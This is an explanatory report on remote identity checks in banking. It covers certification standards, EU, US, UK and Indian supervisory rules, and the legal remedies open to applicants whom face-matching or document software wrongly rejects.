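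A single error rate may suit injection attacks badly, partly because security testers and biometrics testers ask different questions. An expert quoted in Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* explains that biometrics specialists estimate how likely an attack is to work, while computer security specialists want to know whether they got in. An attacker can repeat a successful injection many times with little effort, so knowing that 95 of 100 attempts failed is not very reassuring.

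Certificates under CEN/TS 18099 come in levels. The French company Unissey obtained one at the "substantial" level, according to Biometric Update's *Unissey levels-up biometric injection attack detection certification*. The planned international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, is likely to give more weight to attacks that are harder to detect and block. Its working group planned four meetings for 2026. Until the group finishes the standard, buyers outside Europe have no international standard to cite in a contract.

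**ETSI TS 119 461.** EU trust services, such as companies that issue the certificates behind legally recognised electronic signatures, have to establish who their customers are. ETSI (2025) sets requirements for the whole process, so its specification is closer to NIST's guidelines than to a laboratory test. Applicants can use a passport, national identity card or other official document that is at least as reliable, and they must present the original. A driving licence therefore qualifies only if its security features and issuing process compare well with those of a passport or identity card. Customers can also use an existing electronic identity, which must meet a higher level of assurance if the service wants the stricter of ETSI's two grades.

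Specialist laboratories carry out the biometric tests. *What is the ETSI TS 119 461 standard?*, a guide by the French certification company LSTI, explains that they test liveness detection under ISO/IEC 30107-3 and that the evaluation must also confirm protection against injection. Auditors then use the false acceptance rate and APCER as evidence. Europe requires an injection test for these services, while FIDO asks only for documentation.

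The error rates a trust service must achieve are less clear. Biometric Update's *Namirial obtains ETSI certification for remote identity proofing* reports that the Italian company met "required accuracy thresholds" for false matches and false rejections, but gives no numbers and does not say who set them. A customer comparing certified services should therefore ask for the measured rates. CEN's *Personal identification* (2026), a specification in final draft, sets out requirements for face recognition products, so more explicit European requirements may follow.

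The February 2025 version of ETSI's specification is still current. ETSI is turning it into a full European standard, EN 319 461, but the July 2026 text was still a draft under review, according to Innovatrics' *ETSI TS 119 461*. In *Why ETSI TS 119 461 certification matters for remote onboarding*, Namirial predicts that the specification will probably replace national schemes in France and Spain and the German financial regulator's requirements. Namirial sells a certified service and would benefit from this change, but a single set of rules would also spare providers a different audit in each country.

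## What do financial supervisors require of firms?

Financial supervisors expect firms to test their identity checks, monitor them and keep records, but mostly let firms decide which error rates are acceptable. The main rules in force in the EU, the US, the UK and India set no maximum false rejection rate. They exist to keep criminals out of the financial system, so a bank can wrongly reject many genuine applicants and still comply.

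### The European Banking Authority's guidelines

The European Banking Authority (EBA) writes guidance for financial firms and the national bodies that supervise them. The EBA's *Guidelines on the use of Remote Customer Onboarding Solutions* (2022) have applied since 2 October 2023. Firms and supervisors must make every effort to follow them, and each supervisor had to declare whether it would comply.

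Before using an identity check, a firm should assess whether the check collects complete and accurate data and how it affects the firm's risks. The firm should test for impersonation fraud and test the whole process for its intended customers and products. A bank that wants pensioners as customers would therefore struggle to justify testing only on its own young employees. The firm must be able to show its supervisor what it tested and found.

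For checks that involve no contact with an employee, the EBA expects good lighting, clear pictures taken during the check, liveness detection, and "strong and reliable algorithms" to compare the face with the document. It doesn't define "strong" or "reliable", so a bank could call a face matcher reliable even if it missed the Rally's 1% goal for false non-matches and met only its 5% threshold.

The guidelines allow liveness detection that doesn't ask the customer to do anything, so banks don't have to require a blink. However, they recommend asking customers to perform actions in a random order where possible, to guard against synthetic identities and coercion. They don't mention customers who, like Pragya Prasun, can't perform these actions.

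If the evidence is too poor to confirm who the applicant is, the firm should stop the process and either restart it or move to a face-to-face check. If the software's confidence level is too low, the firm should add other controls. A face-to-face check helps a genuine applicant more than a retry does, but an online bank with no branches may be able to offer only a retry.

Firms should keep monitoring an identity check after they introduce it, for example through sample tests, automated quality reports or manual reviews. They should carry out an extra review if their money-laundering risk changes, they find a defect, fraud attempts seem to increase or the law changes. A sudden rise in refusals is not on this list, though a firm could reasonably treat it as a sign of a defect.

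When a firm finds that errors have affected its checks, it should review the customer relationships involved and consider restricting, closing or reporting them. The review can uncover impostors but not genuine applicants who were turned away, since they never became customers. If a faulty update causes software to accept ten forged cards and refuse 300 genuine applicants, the firm should look for the customers who used the forged cards, but the guidelines don't call for contacting the applicants it refused.

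A firm that outsources the identity check must use regular reports, ongoing monitoring, site visits or sample tests to make sure the supplier follows the firm's own procedures. It must also make sure the supplier tells it about proposed changes. A new software version or threshold can suddenly change error rates.

Firms must state in their written procedures which steps are automatic and which need a person. They should also time-stamp the images and data they have to retain, and store them so that someone can check the decision later. Under the underlying EU directive, the retention period starts when the customer relationship ends, so the rule is poorly suited to applicants who never became customers.

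### The EU's move towards electronic identification

The European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation (AMLR) replaces much of that directive from 10 July 2027 and applies directly in every member state. Article 22, *Identification and verification of the identity of customers and beneficial owners* (2024), lists the details firms must collect, including a customer's names, nationalities, and place and date of birth.

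Article 22(6) gives firms two ways to verify a person's identity:

- **Point (a):** the customer submits an identity document, passport or equivalent, and the firm consults reliable and independent sources where relevant.
- **Point (b):** the customer uses electronic identification that meets the "substantial" or "high" level of assurance under eIDAS, the EU's law on digital identity, or the firm uses a relevant qualified trust service, meaning one that has official approval under the same law.

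The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) had to write the detailed rules. It started from a draft by the EBA and opened a consultation in February 2026 on its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026).

In the February draft, AMLA's *Article 7 Verification measures conducted on a non-face-to-face basis* (2026) required firms to verify remote customers through electronic identification or a qualified trust service. Firms could use a photographed document only if neither was available or the customer could not reasonably be expected to provide either, and they had to be able to justify this choice to their supervisor.

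For document checks, Article 7 of the draft required a secure connection, clear images, time-stamped records and controls to ensure that the applicant was the person pictured on the document. These requirements are much shorter than the EBA's guidance. The article did not mention liveness detection, testing before use or error rates, so a firm would have had to decide for itself which controls were adequate.

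The draft could have increased false rejections by requiring the process to stop if there were "any doubts" about the applicant's identity, since a face matcher's score always leaves some doubt. Article 7 did not repeat the EBA's advice to restart the check or move it face to face. Another article would have allowed firms to offer a face-to-face check, but the draft did not require them to.

### What banks and vendors objected to

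The European Banking Federation (EBF, 2026) objected that AMLA was ranking the two methods by requiring firms to justify document checks, although Article 22(6) does not rank them. It asked AMLA to delete that requirement or confirm that firms could choose either method. It also wanted firms to be allowed to adjust the safeguards to the customer's risk, and to keep using established remote checks until certified electronic ones were widely available.

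The EBF warned that the draft could place a disproportionate burden on people who do not yet have an eIDAS identity. The concern is reasonable, even though banks also benefit from keeping systems they have already paid for. A bank that has to defend every document check to its supervisor may find it easier to refuse customers who need one.

IDnow's *AMLA rewrites AML rules* makes the opposite objection, that the AMLR allows only electronic identification and qualified trust services for remote checks and that AMLA had no authority to add scanned documents as a weaker third route. IDnow sells identity verification, so it has a commercial interest in which methods remain lawful.

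The wording of Article 22(6) supports the banks' reading more than IDnow's, because point (a) accepts documents without limiting their use to face-to-face meetings. AMLA's ranking may still be lawful, because the AMLR also instructs AMLA to specify which sources firms may rely on. The EU's courts would have to decide whether that power extends to preferring one method over another.

### What the final standards say

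AMLA received 325 responses and dated its final report 30 September 2026. In the report, AMLA says it refined the draft in response to feedback, but it kept the ranking. *The End of the Onboarding Snapshot* (Díaz Santos, 2026) reports that electronic identification remains the default for remote customers, and that a firm using another method must still be able to "justify why the customer could not be verified" electronically. The February draft contained the same words, so the duty that banks had asked AMLA to delete remains.

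Díaz Santos, who works for an anti-money-laundering software vendor, thinks the text is stable enough for firms to build on and quotes AMLA as seeing no need for "major adjustments" to the earlier draft. But AMLA used nearly the same phrase in February about the draft it had inherited from the EBA, so the phrase is weak evidence of how much changed between February and September.

The European Commission had not adopted the standards as of 24 November 2026. AMLA proposes that they apply six months after they enter into force. They would have to enter into force by 10 January 2027 to apply from the same day as the AMLR, and the European Parliament and the Council can object before then. So firms will probably have to follow Article 22(6) for a time without the detailed standards.

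The existing guidelines cover only the financial sector, but the new standards will also cover other businesses with anti-money-laundering duties, according to In Principle's *Remote onboarding of new customers*, a law firm's guide. AMLA will supervise some large firms itself. According to Identigate's *EU AMLR 2027* (2026), AMLA expects to select at least 40 high-risk financial institutions by the end of 2027 and be fully ready to supervise them by mid-2028.

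### What a digitally signed credential proves

AMLA's preference for electronic identification makes sense technically, because software no longer has to judge whether a photographed card looks genuine.

A passport chip is the simplest example. The issuing country stores the holder's details and portrait on the chip and signs them with a secret key. An app reads the chip through the phone's contactless reader and checks the signature with the country's public key. If someone has changed a letter of the name or replaced the portrait, the signature no longer matches the data.

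A valid signature proves that the country issued those details with that portrait. A passport with a valid signature may still have been cancelled, for example after a theft. The person holding the phone may also not be the passport's owner, so a bank still needs a selfie and liveness detection.

The EU identity wallet, a phone app that holds signed credentials, also ties a credential to its holder. The phone proves it has a secret key linked to the credential, and the user unlocks the wallet with a PIN or biometric. The bank receives signed details and doesn't need to compare faces itself.

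| Source of error | Passport chip | Identity wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Software misjudges a printed card | Removed | Removed |
| Software can't extract the portrait from a photo of the card | Removed | Removed |
| Face matcher or liveness detection makes a mistake | Remains | Moves to the point where the user obtains the wallet |
| Real person passes the check for someone else | Remains | Remains |
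| Device problem stops a genuine person | The phone can't read the chip | The user loses the phone or can't unlock the wallet |

In the earlier example, 15.4% of genuine applicants failed overall, mostly because the document step refused 10%. If chip reading replaced that step and failed for 2% of genuine applicants, the total would fall to 7.8%, on the same assumptions.

People who can't use the chip would not benefit from that improvement. Suppose 800 of 1,000 genuine applicants have a suitable passport and phone, and the other 200 go through the old check. About 63 of the 800 and 31 of the 200 would fail. The overall rejection rate would drop to roughly 9%, but the 200 applicants using the old check, a fifth of the total, would account for a third of the rejections. A bank that reported only the overall rate would hide this difference.

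A wallet makes the identity check at enrolment much more important. Biometric Update's *EU publishes implementing act for remote EUDI Wallet onboarding* covers the Commission's rules for doing this check remotely. A genuine person who is wrongly rejected at enrolment loses the preferred route at every bank, and every bank that trusts the wallet may accept an impostor who passes the check. Even so, one careful enrolment check is probably better than dozens of mediocre ones.

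### Who may be left without one

EU law requires each member state to offer at least one digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, and EY's *How to prepare your CDD and onboarding for the EU AML overhaul* says financial firms must accept wallets by 2027. Most people may not use a wallet even when one is available, and those who live outside the EU, own an old phone or have no recognised identity document may be unable to get one.

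Under the EU's digital identity law, people can choose whether to use a digital identity wallet, and those without one must not face restrictions or disadvantages in access to services. Although AMLA prefers electronic identification in its standards, a bank could conflict with this law if it made document checks slow or hard to find in order to steer people towards wallets.

The February draft recognised that asylum seekers, refugees, homeless people and others may have good reasons for lacking a standard document. The AMLR still requires firms to collect these customers' details, but the draft let firms obtain them through "other credible means". Springlex's *Preamble Recitals*, a copy of the draft's introduction, also mentions young children without a passport whose parents act for them. This flexibility is useful only if a bank authorises staff to use it, because an app that accepts only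 three types of document will reject a letter from a refugee agency.

### Why the AI Act does little about selfie checks

The EU AI Act of 2024 classes remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a crowd, as high-risk. It expressly excludes from this category systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be, so comparing a selfie with a passport portrait is not high-risk under this heading.

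The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, state how accurate the system is and design it so that people can oversee it. These requirements don't cover selfie checks. A bank buying one can ask for the same guarantees in the contract, but a small bank may have little bargaining power.

The Act excludes one-to-one checks on the grounds that they are likely to have only a minor effect on fundamental rights compared with systems that can scan many people without their involvement. That is true of surveillance, since an applicant knows she is taking a selfie. The argument for a gap is that the Act does not account for mistaken refusals, which can keep someone from receiving wages or renting a home. Taking part willingly does not reduce that harm.

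However, high-risk status would make a fairly accurate technology more expensive, and other laws already regulate banks and biometric data. Extending the Act to face matchers alone would leave out document software, which probably causes more wrongful rejections than they do. A narrower rule requiring vendors to publish error rates for the complete check, broken down by group, would address wrongful rejections more directly.

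Searches for duplicate accounts are harder to classify. A system that also compares a selfie with thousands of existing customers no longer has the sole purpose of confirming one person's claim, so banks cannot safely assume that the exclusion for one-to-one checks covers it. But the Act defines remote biometric identification as identifying people without their active involvement, and an applicant who takes a selfie is actively involved, so these searches may fall outside that definition anyway.

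### The United States

The Customer Identification Program rule requires a US bank to collect a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number. The bank must then verify enough of this to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. It may use documents, other methods such as database checks, or both. The rule does not mention selfies or liveness detection and sets no limits on error rates.

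The EBA wants firms to finish their initial checks before a new customer's first transaction, but the US rule lets a bank verify identity within a reasonable time after it opens the account. The bank must set out in its procedures what customers can do in the meantime and when it will refuse or close an account. This lets a bank open a restricted account for a genuine applicant whose licence won't scan, instead of turning her away, but it also gives an impostor more time.

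Banks must keep the customer's identifying details for five years after the account closes. They must also record how they verified those details and keep that record for five years after making it. The record must describe any document the bank relied on and how the bank resolved important discrepancies. The rule does not require banks to keep a copy of the document or the selfie, so a later reviewer may have less to examine than under the EBA's guidelines.

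In November 2024 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers these rules, issued an alert about deepfakes. FinCEN said financial firms had been reporting more suspected cases since 2023, often involving altered or generated identity documents. It listed warning signs and asked firms to use a standard phrase in their reports so that it could find these cases. The alert created no new duty to test identity checks.

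Genuine customers can also show some of the warning signs. An impostor may blame technical glitches during a live check and ask to switch to another means of communication to avoid scrutiny, but a genuine customer with a weak connection may make the same request. FinCEN cautioned that no single sign proves fraud, so a bank that automatically refused anyone who showed one would be ignoring that advice.

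FinCEN proposed new due diligence rules on 17 November 2026, mostly about identifying the people who own or control companies. Díaz Santos explains that banks would have to identify a company's owners when it first opens an account, when new facts cast doubt on what the bank knows, and otherwise according to risk. They would no longer have to identify the owners again for every new account, a change FinCEN had already introduced as temporary relief in February.

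Repeating fewer checks would reduce the chances of rejecting a genuine customer. But the proposal would also let banks ask about immigration status and work authorisation where these are relevant to fraud, identity misrepresentation or sanctions evasion. These questions could make it even harder for immigrants with few records to open accounts. The proposal is open for comment for 60 days after its official publication.

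### The United Kingdom and the Monzo fine

The UK's Money Laundering Regulations of 2017 require firms to verify a customer's identity using a reliable source that is independent of the customer. An electronic process can qualify if it is secure from fraud and misuse and gives an appropriate level of assurance that the person is who they claim to be. The regulations do not specify that level. First AML's *Verification under AMLR, Regulation (EU) 2024/1624 vs UK MLR2017*, a vendor's comparison, describes the UK approach as a broad, risk-based mix of sources and the EU's as more prescriptive.

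Firms can use the government's digital identity trust framework to find suppliers that meet a common standard. Independent auditors certify companies against it, and a 2025 law gave the scheme a statutory basis. Certification is voluntary, and a bank that uses a certified company remains responsible for its own checks. The bank can cite the certificate as evidence that a process is secure, but the certificate doesn't establish that the process suits a particular customer or risk.

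In July 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority fined the app-based bank Monzo £21.1 million for weak controls against financial crime between October 2018 and August 2020. Monzo had accepted customers who gave implausible addresses, including Buckingham Palace, 10 Downing Street and the bank's own office. It grew from about 600,000 customers in 2018 to more than 5.8 million in 2022.

The regulator also penalised Monzo for breaking a restriction it had imposed in August 2020, which barred the bank from opening accounts for high-risk customers. Monzo signed up more than 34,000 of them between then and June 2022.

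The case is evidence that a bank can verify its customers' faces and still know too little about them. Better face matching would not have solved either problem. A customer can submit a genuine selfie and passport and still give a false address, because a British passport doesn't include one. The 34,000 were classed as high-risk, which does not mean they deceived an identity check.

A fine like this also gives a bank a reason to refuse more doubtful cases, since regulators rarely learn of wrongful refusals. A supervisor could counter this by asking for evidence about wrongful refusals in the same inspection.

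### India's rules for video checks

The Reserve Bank of India requires a trained bank employee to conduct video identity checks live and vary the questions so that an impostor can't prepare for them. The software must include liveness detection and highly accurate face matching, but the bank remains responsible for identifying the customer. If the connection breaks, the employee must start a new session.

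The recording must show the date, time and the customer's location, and the customer must be in India. The account becomes usable only after a further internal audit. Indian banks therefore need people involved in at least two stages, whereas a fully automated European check involves none. Human review should catch some obvious software errors.

People who confirm their national identity number with a one-time code can use a simpler process to open an account with a balance limit of 100,000 rupees. The bank must block further use of the account after a year unless they complete the full check. The limit reduces what an impostor can do with the account while letting a genuine customer start using it. The rules on disabled customers that followed Prasun's case also apply.

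### Does any supervisor limit false rejections?

The rules differ a great deal on human involvement and records, but hardly at all on error rates:

| Rules | Maximum false rejection rate | Comparison of error rates between groups | Human involvement | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBA guidelines | None | Not required | Firm decides which steps need a person; poor evidence leads to a restart or face-to-face check | Time-stamped, readable images and data |
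| AMLA's February draft of Article 7 | None | Not required | Not specified | Time-stamped copies that allow later checks |
| US identification rule | None | Not required | Bank sets procedures for cases it can't verify | Customer details and a description of how the bank verified them |
| UK regulations | None | Not required | Not specified | Evidence kept for five years after the relationship ends |
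| Indian video rules | None | Not required, but banks must not exclude disabled people | Live employee and later audit | Video with date, time and location |

Supervisors in these regimes set no maximum false rejection rate, and NIST's limits on false rejections do not bind banks. Supervisors can ask firms for error rates, however. Malaysia's central bank, for example, tells firms to measure the false acceptance rate of automated checks and keep it low, although this protects against impostors and does not prevent wrongful refusals.

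There are good reasons not to copy a laboratory limit on false rejections into banking law. A bank can't calculate its false rejection rate from refusals alone. It could also meet the limit by accepting almost everyone, so the law would need a matching limit on false acceptances. A single limit might suit a large bank with young customers but lead a small one to stop serving older people.

Supervisors could avoid most of these problems by first requiring firms to measure wrongful refusals. Each firm could run the staff trials and follow-up samples described earlier and report the results, along with the number of people in each group. The EBA already expects firms to test the whole process and to use sample tests afterwards, so adding wrongful refusals to those tests would be a modest change. The results would give supervisors the data they need to choose a sensible limit later.

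## How can a rejected applicant challenge the decision?

A rejected applicant can usually try again, but often has no legal right to have a person review the decision or to learn what went wrong. The EU gives broader rights than the United States and will add to them in July 2027. An American refused a checking account over a failed selfie check may have no federal right to an explanation. None of the laws described here requires a bank to accept someone whose identity it still can't verify.

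The remedy an applicant needs depends on why she failed. If her picture was blurred, she needs another attempt or another route, such as a branch visit. If the software always misreads her genuine card, she needs a person to review it. If a database contains an error, she needs an explanation, because she can't correct a record she doesn't know about. If the firm offers none of these, she needs an outside body such as an ombudsman, regulator or court. The law deals mostly with review, explanation and outside complaints, and largely leaves firms to decide whether to allow another attempt.

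### The European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people rights over decisions that software makes alone. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, Article 22 applies when a decision about an individual rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone a bank account this way probably qualifies. The GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, and having nowhere to receive wages is arguably worse.

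A firm may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Face matching uses biometric data, so it requires either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. The GDPR doesn't give people an outright right to another method, but consent must be freely given, so a bank relying on it should normally offer a way to prove identity without a selfie.

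A bank could say that its vendor produced the score, while the vendor says that the bank made the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about credit scores from the German agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could cover an identity vendor whose "fail" a bank almost always follows, though the court has not ruled on that. If the vendor only processes data on the bank's instructions, the duties probably stay with the bank.

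The EU Court of Justice described what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025. A phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough, but giving her a mathematical formula would not. After a failed selfie check, a bank might say that the portrait on the card was too faded and that a newer document would probably have passed. If a firm claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to the data protection authority or court, which decides what the applicant may see.

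Article 22 applies only when the decision is fully automated. If an employee with real authority considered the case and still refused, the applicant can't use Article 22 to demand a second review.

The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025. According to EDRi (2026), a digital rights group that opposes the change, the proposal would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. It would also let firms treat automation as necessary for a contract even when a person could make the same decision. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text from the member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October. That position includes safeguards for using sensitive data in biometric verification, according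 to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, which also reports that talks between the institutions could not begin until Parliament had settled its own position. Parliament's June draft largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions that its civil liberties committee had proposed, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The existing Article 22 stays in force until the institutions agree.

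### What the AMLR adds in 2027

From 10 July 2027, rejected applicants will have a right designed for their situation. The EU's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024), part of the AMLR, lets firms use automated processes to decide whether to take on a customer, on three conditions:

- The system may use only data that the firm obtained for customer due diligence.
- Any decision to accept or refuse a customer, or to change how closely the firm checks them, must be subject to "meaningful human intervention".
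- The customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a report of suspected money laundering.

Nonnemann explains in *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing* that the AMLR supplements the GDPR. The AMLR covers decisions "resulting from" automated processes, not only those that software makes alone. An applicant should therefore be able to challenge a refusal even if an employee approved it, which Article 22 of the GDPR does not guarantee.

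Article 76 probably gives rejected applicants the right to an explanation, but its wording leaves some doubt. The right belongs to "the customer", while another paragraph of the article mentions "customers or prospective customers", so a bank might argue that someone it turned away never became a customer. That argument looks weak because the condition on human intervention refers to refusing to enter a relationship "with a customer", which must include people the firm has not yet accepted.

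It is also unclear whether a person must look at every case. The condition covers acceptances as well as refusals. If a bank with 100,000 applicants a year spent five minutes on each, the reviews would take about 8,300 hours, the work of roughly five full-time employees. A bank could afford that, but reviewers who approve almost everything may soon stop looking closely. Nonnemann writes that manual review of every customer is no longer realistic for large institutions. Reviewing all refusals and a sample of acceptances would be a better use of staff, if supervisors accept that it meets the condition.

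Article 76 sets no deadline for the explanation and names no outside body to hear the challenge. A refused applicant can still complain to a data protection authority or go to court under the GDPR, and can claim compensation for harm caused by a breach of the GDPR. The authority can make a bank explain or reconsider its decision, but has no general power to make the bank open an account.

### The right to a basic account

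A 2014 directive gives people living legally in the EU, including asylum seekers and people with no fixed address, the right to a payment account with basic features, which they can enforce through national law. A bank must open the account or refuse within ten business days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific reason in writing, free of charge, and tell the applicant how to complain and which authority and dispute body to contact.

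This right is of limited help to people who fail identity checks. The bank must refuse if opening the account would breach anti-money-laundering law, as it usually would if the bank had not verified the applicant. The bank may also withhold its reason if giving it would undermine that law. And if the bank treats an unreadable passport photo as an incomplete application, the ten days may never start. The right is most helpful to someone who can prove their identity in a way the bank's app doesn't accept, because it gives them grounds to insist that the bank consider their application.

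### The United Kingdom

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. The new rules are not retroactive, so earlier refusals remain under the old ones (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). Firms can now use software alone to make most decisions with significant effects if they provide four safeguards: telling the person about the decision, and letting them respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

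The stricter rules still apply to sensitive data, which includes biometric data used to identify someone. A firm may not let software refuse an applicant based even partly on a face match unless one of two conditions is met. The first is that the applicant explicitly consented to the use of all the data behind the decision. A bank that combines a selfie score with another company's fraud records may struggle to meet this condition, because the applicant probably consented only to the use of her selfie. The second is that the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and there is also a substantial public interest. The more permissive rules apply to a refusal based only on a document check.

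The four safeguards cover only decisions made without "meaningful human involvement". An applicant rejected by software can therefore have more rights than one rejected by an employee, even if the employee decided quickly. The government can use regulations to define meaningful involvement, and the data protection regulator opened a consultation on its guidance in March 2026.

Since 19 June 2026, organisations have also had to follow a statutory process for data protection complaints, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. They must acknowledge a complaint within 30 days and resolve it without undue delay, the National Law Review reports.

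The Financial Ombudsman Service may be more useful to a refused applicant. It is free, and it accepts complaints from potential customers as well as existing ones. The firm usually has eight weeks to respond first. The ombudsman then decides what is fair and reasonable, not only whether the firm broke a rule. The decision binds the firm if the applicant accepts it. The ombudsman can award compensation for a badly handled application, but it generally treats a firm's choice of customers as a commercial decision, so an applicant who wins may receive an apology and some money but still have no account.

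### The United States

Federal law gives applicants no general right to have a person review a bank's automated decision. Two laws require notices, and which applies depends on where the bank got its information and what the applicant asked for.

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a firm that refuses someone even partly because of a consumer report, such as a credit file or a record of previous bank accounts, must give them a notice. The notice must name the agency that supplied the report and explain the right to get a free copy within 60 days and dispute any errors. The agency then generally has 30 days to investigate. The firm doesn't have to say what in the report led to the refusal, or reconsider if the agency corrects the report. Most courts have held that only public authorities can enforce the notice requirement, so an applicant who never received a notice usually can't sue over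 it.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers loans and credit cards. A lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses her, it must either give the specific reasons or say that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. "We could not verify your identity" is probably specific enough, though she won't learn from it whether the problem was her ID card, her face or her address. The lender can instead treat the application as incomplete and ask for more information, which gives her another attempt.

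Neither law covers a bank that refuses a checking account because its own software found that a selfie didn't match a licence. There is no consumer report, and the applicant didn't ask for credit. The Customer Identification Program rule doesn't require the bank to give a reason or offer a review either. The applicant can complain to a federal regulator, which may pass the complaint to the bank but doesn't normally settle individual disputes.

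Database checks are harder to classify under the Act. Credit bureaus sell names, addresses and Social Security numbers for identity checks, and the industry has long treated these details as outside the definition of a consumer report. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in December 2024 to bring much of this data under the Act, but withdrew the proposal in May 2025. An applicant refused because of an old address in such a database may therefore never learn which company supplied it.

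Unemployment claimants have a stronger right, because federal law requires states to offer a fair hearing to anyone whose claim they deny. But this right may not help a claimant who is still waiting for a video call with an identity provider, because the state has not yet denied her claim.

### One applicant under both systems

Suppose a woman applies online for an ordinary bank account using a genuine identity card whose photo is ten years old. The face matcher rejects her twice, and the app displays a message that it can't open an account.

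In the EU, a rejected applicant can currently ask the bank whether software alone made the decision. If it did, they can ask for a person to review the decision and for an explanation of how the system used their data. The bank generally has a month to answer. A reviewer could invite the applicant to a branch or accept a newer passport. If the applicant asked for a basic account, the bank must also give its reason in writing, unless the anti-money-laundering exception applies. After July 2027, the refusal will need meaningful human intervention even if the applicant doesn't ask for it.

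In the United States, she has no federal right to any of this, although the bank may choose to offer it. Her rights would change if the cause or the product were different:

| Reason for refusal | Product | What federal law gives her |
|---|---|---|
| Selfie didn't match the card | Checking account | No notice, reason or review |
| Selfie didn't match the card | Credit card | The specific reasons, or notice that she can ask for them |
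| Error in a report on her past bank accounts | Checking account | The agency's name, a free copy and a right to dispute the error |
| Error in her credit file | Credit card | Both kinds of notice |

In the first case, her best option is probably to visit a branch or apply to another bank. Applying elsewhere can work if the other bank uses different software, but the old portrait may lead to another rejection.

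### NIST's model

NIST's guidelines for US federal services go further than the law that applies to banks. They use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and the difference matters a good deal to rejected applicants. Temoshok and colleagues divide the duties as follows:

| Subject | Providers shall | Providers should |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints about failures and delays | Offer a redress process that is easy to find and use, and assess whether it resolves problems | |
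| Failed fraud checks | Establish a way for applicants to resolve them | Offer a trusted referee if the check was remote and unattended |
| Failed face matches and missing or mismatched records | Document how they handle errors, and which failures a trusted referee can decide | Offer a trusted referee |
| People who can vouch for an applicant | Accept them for applicants under 18 | Accept them for others, if the risk allows |

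If a record only partly matches because an applicant has moved or changed her name, the trusted referee must look at evidence for the change. Providers that use referees must publicise the service, train and certify the staff, and record each decision. They must also record the reason for any refusal, but they don't have to give it to the applicant.

NIST uses the term "applicant reference" for a person who vouches for an applicant. The reference can confirm the applicant's identity, address, or circumstances, such as homelessness. A shelter worker could vouch for a resident whose documents were stolen. The reference must first pass an identity check at least as strict as the applicant's, and the provider must explain any legal liability the reference takes on. The check protects against invented references, but people without documents may know few people who have them and are willing to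 accept that liability.

Providers may also issue a code that lets an applicant who started online finish at a physical site. This would help someone whose card is genuine but won't scan.

The weakest part of the model is that NIST recommends trusted referees for adults but does not require them. A provider could meet every requirement with a complaints process and never offer an adult a meeting with someone trained to decide unusual cases. NIST also sets no deadline for redress, so a provider could comply while applicants wait for weeks.

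### What a firm may not reveal

Anti-money-laundering law forbids a firm from telling a customer that it has reported a suspicion about them, because a warning could let a criminal move the money or destroy evidence. The AMLR's exception to the right to an explanation reflects this ban. But a genuine applicant who is refused without a reason cannot tell whether the bank suspects a crime or the scanner failed.

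If a bank explained every rejection except those where it had filed a suspicious activity report, applicants who got no explanation could infer that a report existed. The bank could avoid this by sending everyone who fails the same basic notice and offer of a review. This keeps reports secret and still gives genuine applicants a way to challenge the decision, though it tells them less than a specific reason would.

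Detailed reasons can also help fraudsters, which is why NIST restricts what failed applicants may learn. A bank can immediately give a reason such as "the picture of your card was too dark", which helps a genuine applicant and reveals little about anybody's records. But "the birth date is wrong" confirms that the other details are right, so the bank can leave reasons like that to a reviewer who has seen more evidence of who the applicant is.

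### How reliable is the reviewer?

Human review helps only if the reviewer is reasonably accurate and doesn't simply repeat the software's verdict. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), Australian passport officers compared people standing in front of them with photographs. They wrongly rejected 6% of the genuine photographs and wrongly accepted 14% of those that showed someone else. Officers with many years of service did no better than new ones, which supports NIST's requirement to test reviewers every year instead of relying on experience.

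Reviewers are also influenced by knowing an earlier verdict. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked several hundred volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some saw an earlier verdict of "same" or "different", supposedly from a computer or another person. Their ratings shifted towards the verdict they saw, though it did not make them worse at telling faces apart.

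Even a modest shift could matter. In the earlier example, software with 5% error rates refuses 4,950 genuine applicants and 950 fraudulent ones. Suppose reviewers are as accurate as the passport officers, and that seeing the software's refusal raises the similarity they require by half a standard deviation, a figure invented for this example.

| | Genuine applicants still refused | Fraudulent applicants admitted |
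|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who don't know the software's verdict | 297 (6%) | 133 (14%) |
| Reviewers who have seen it | 721 (15%) | 54 (6%) |

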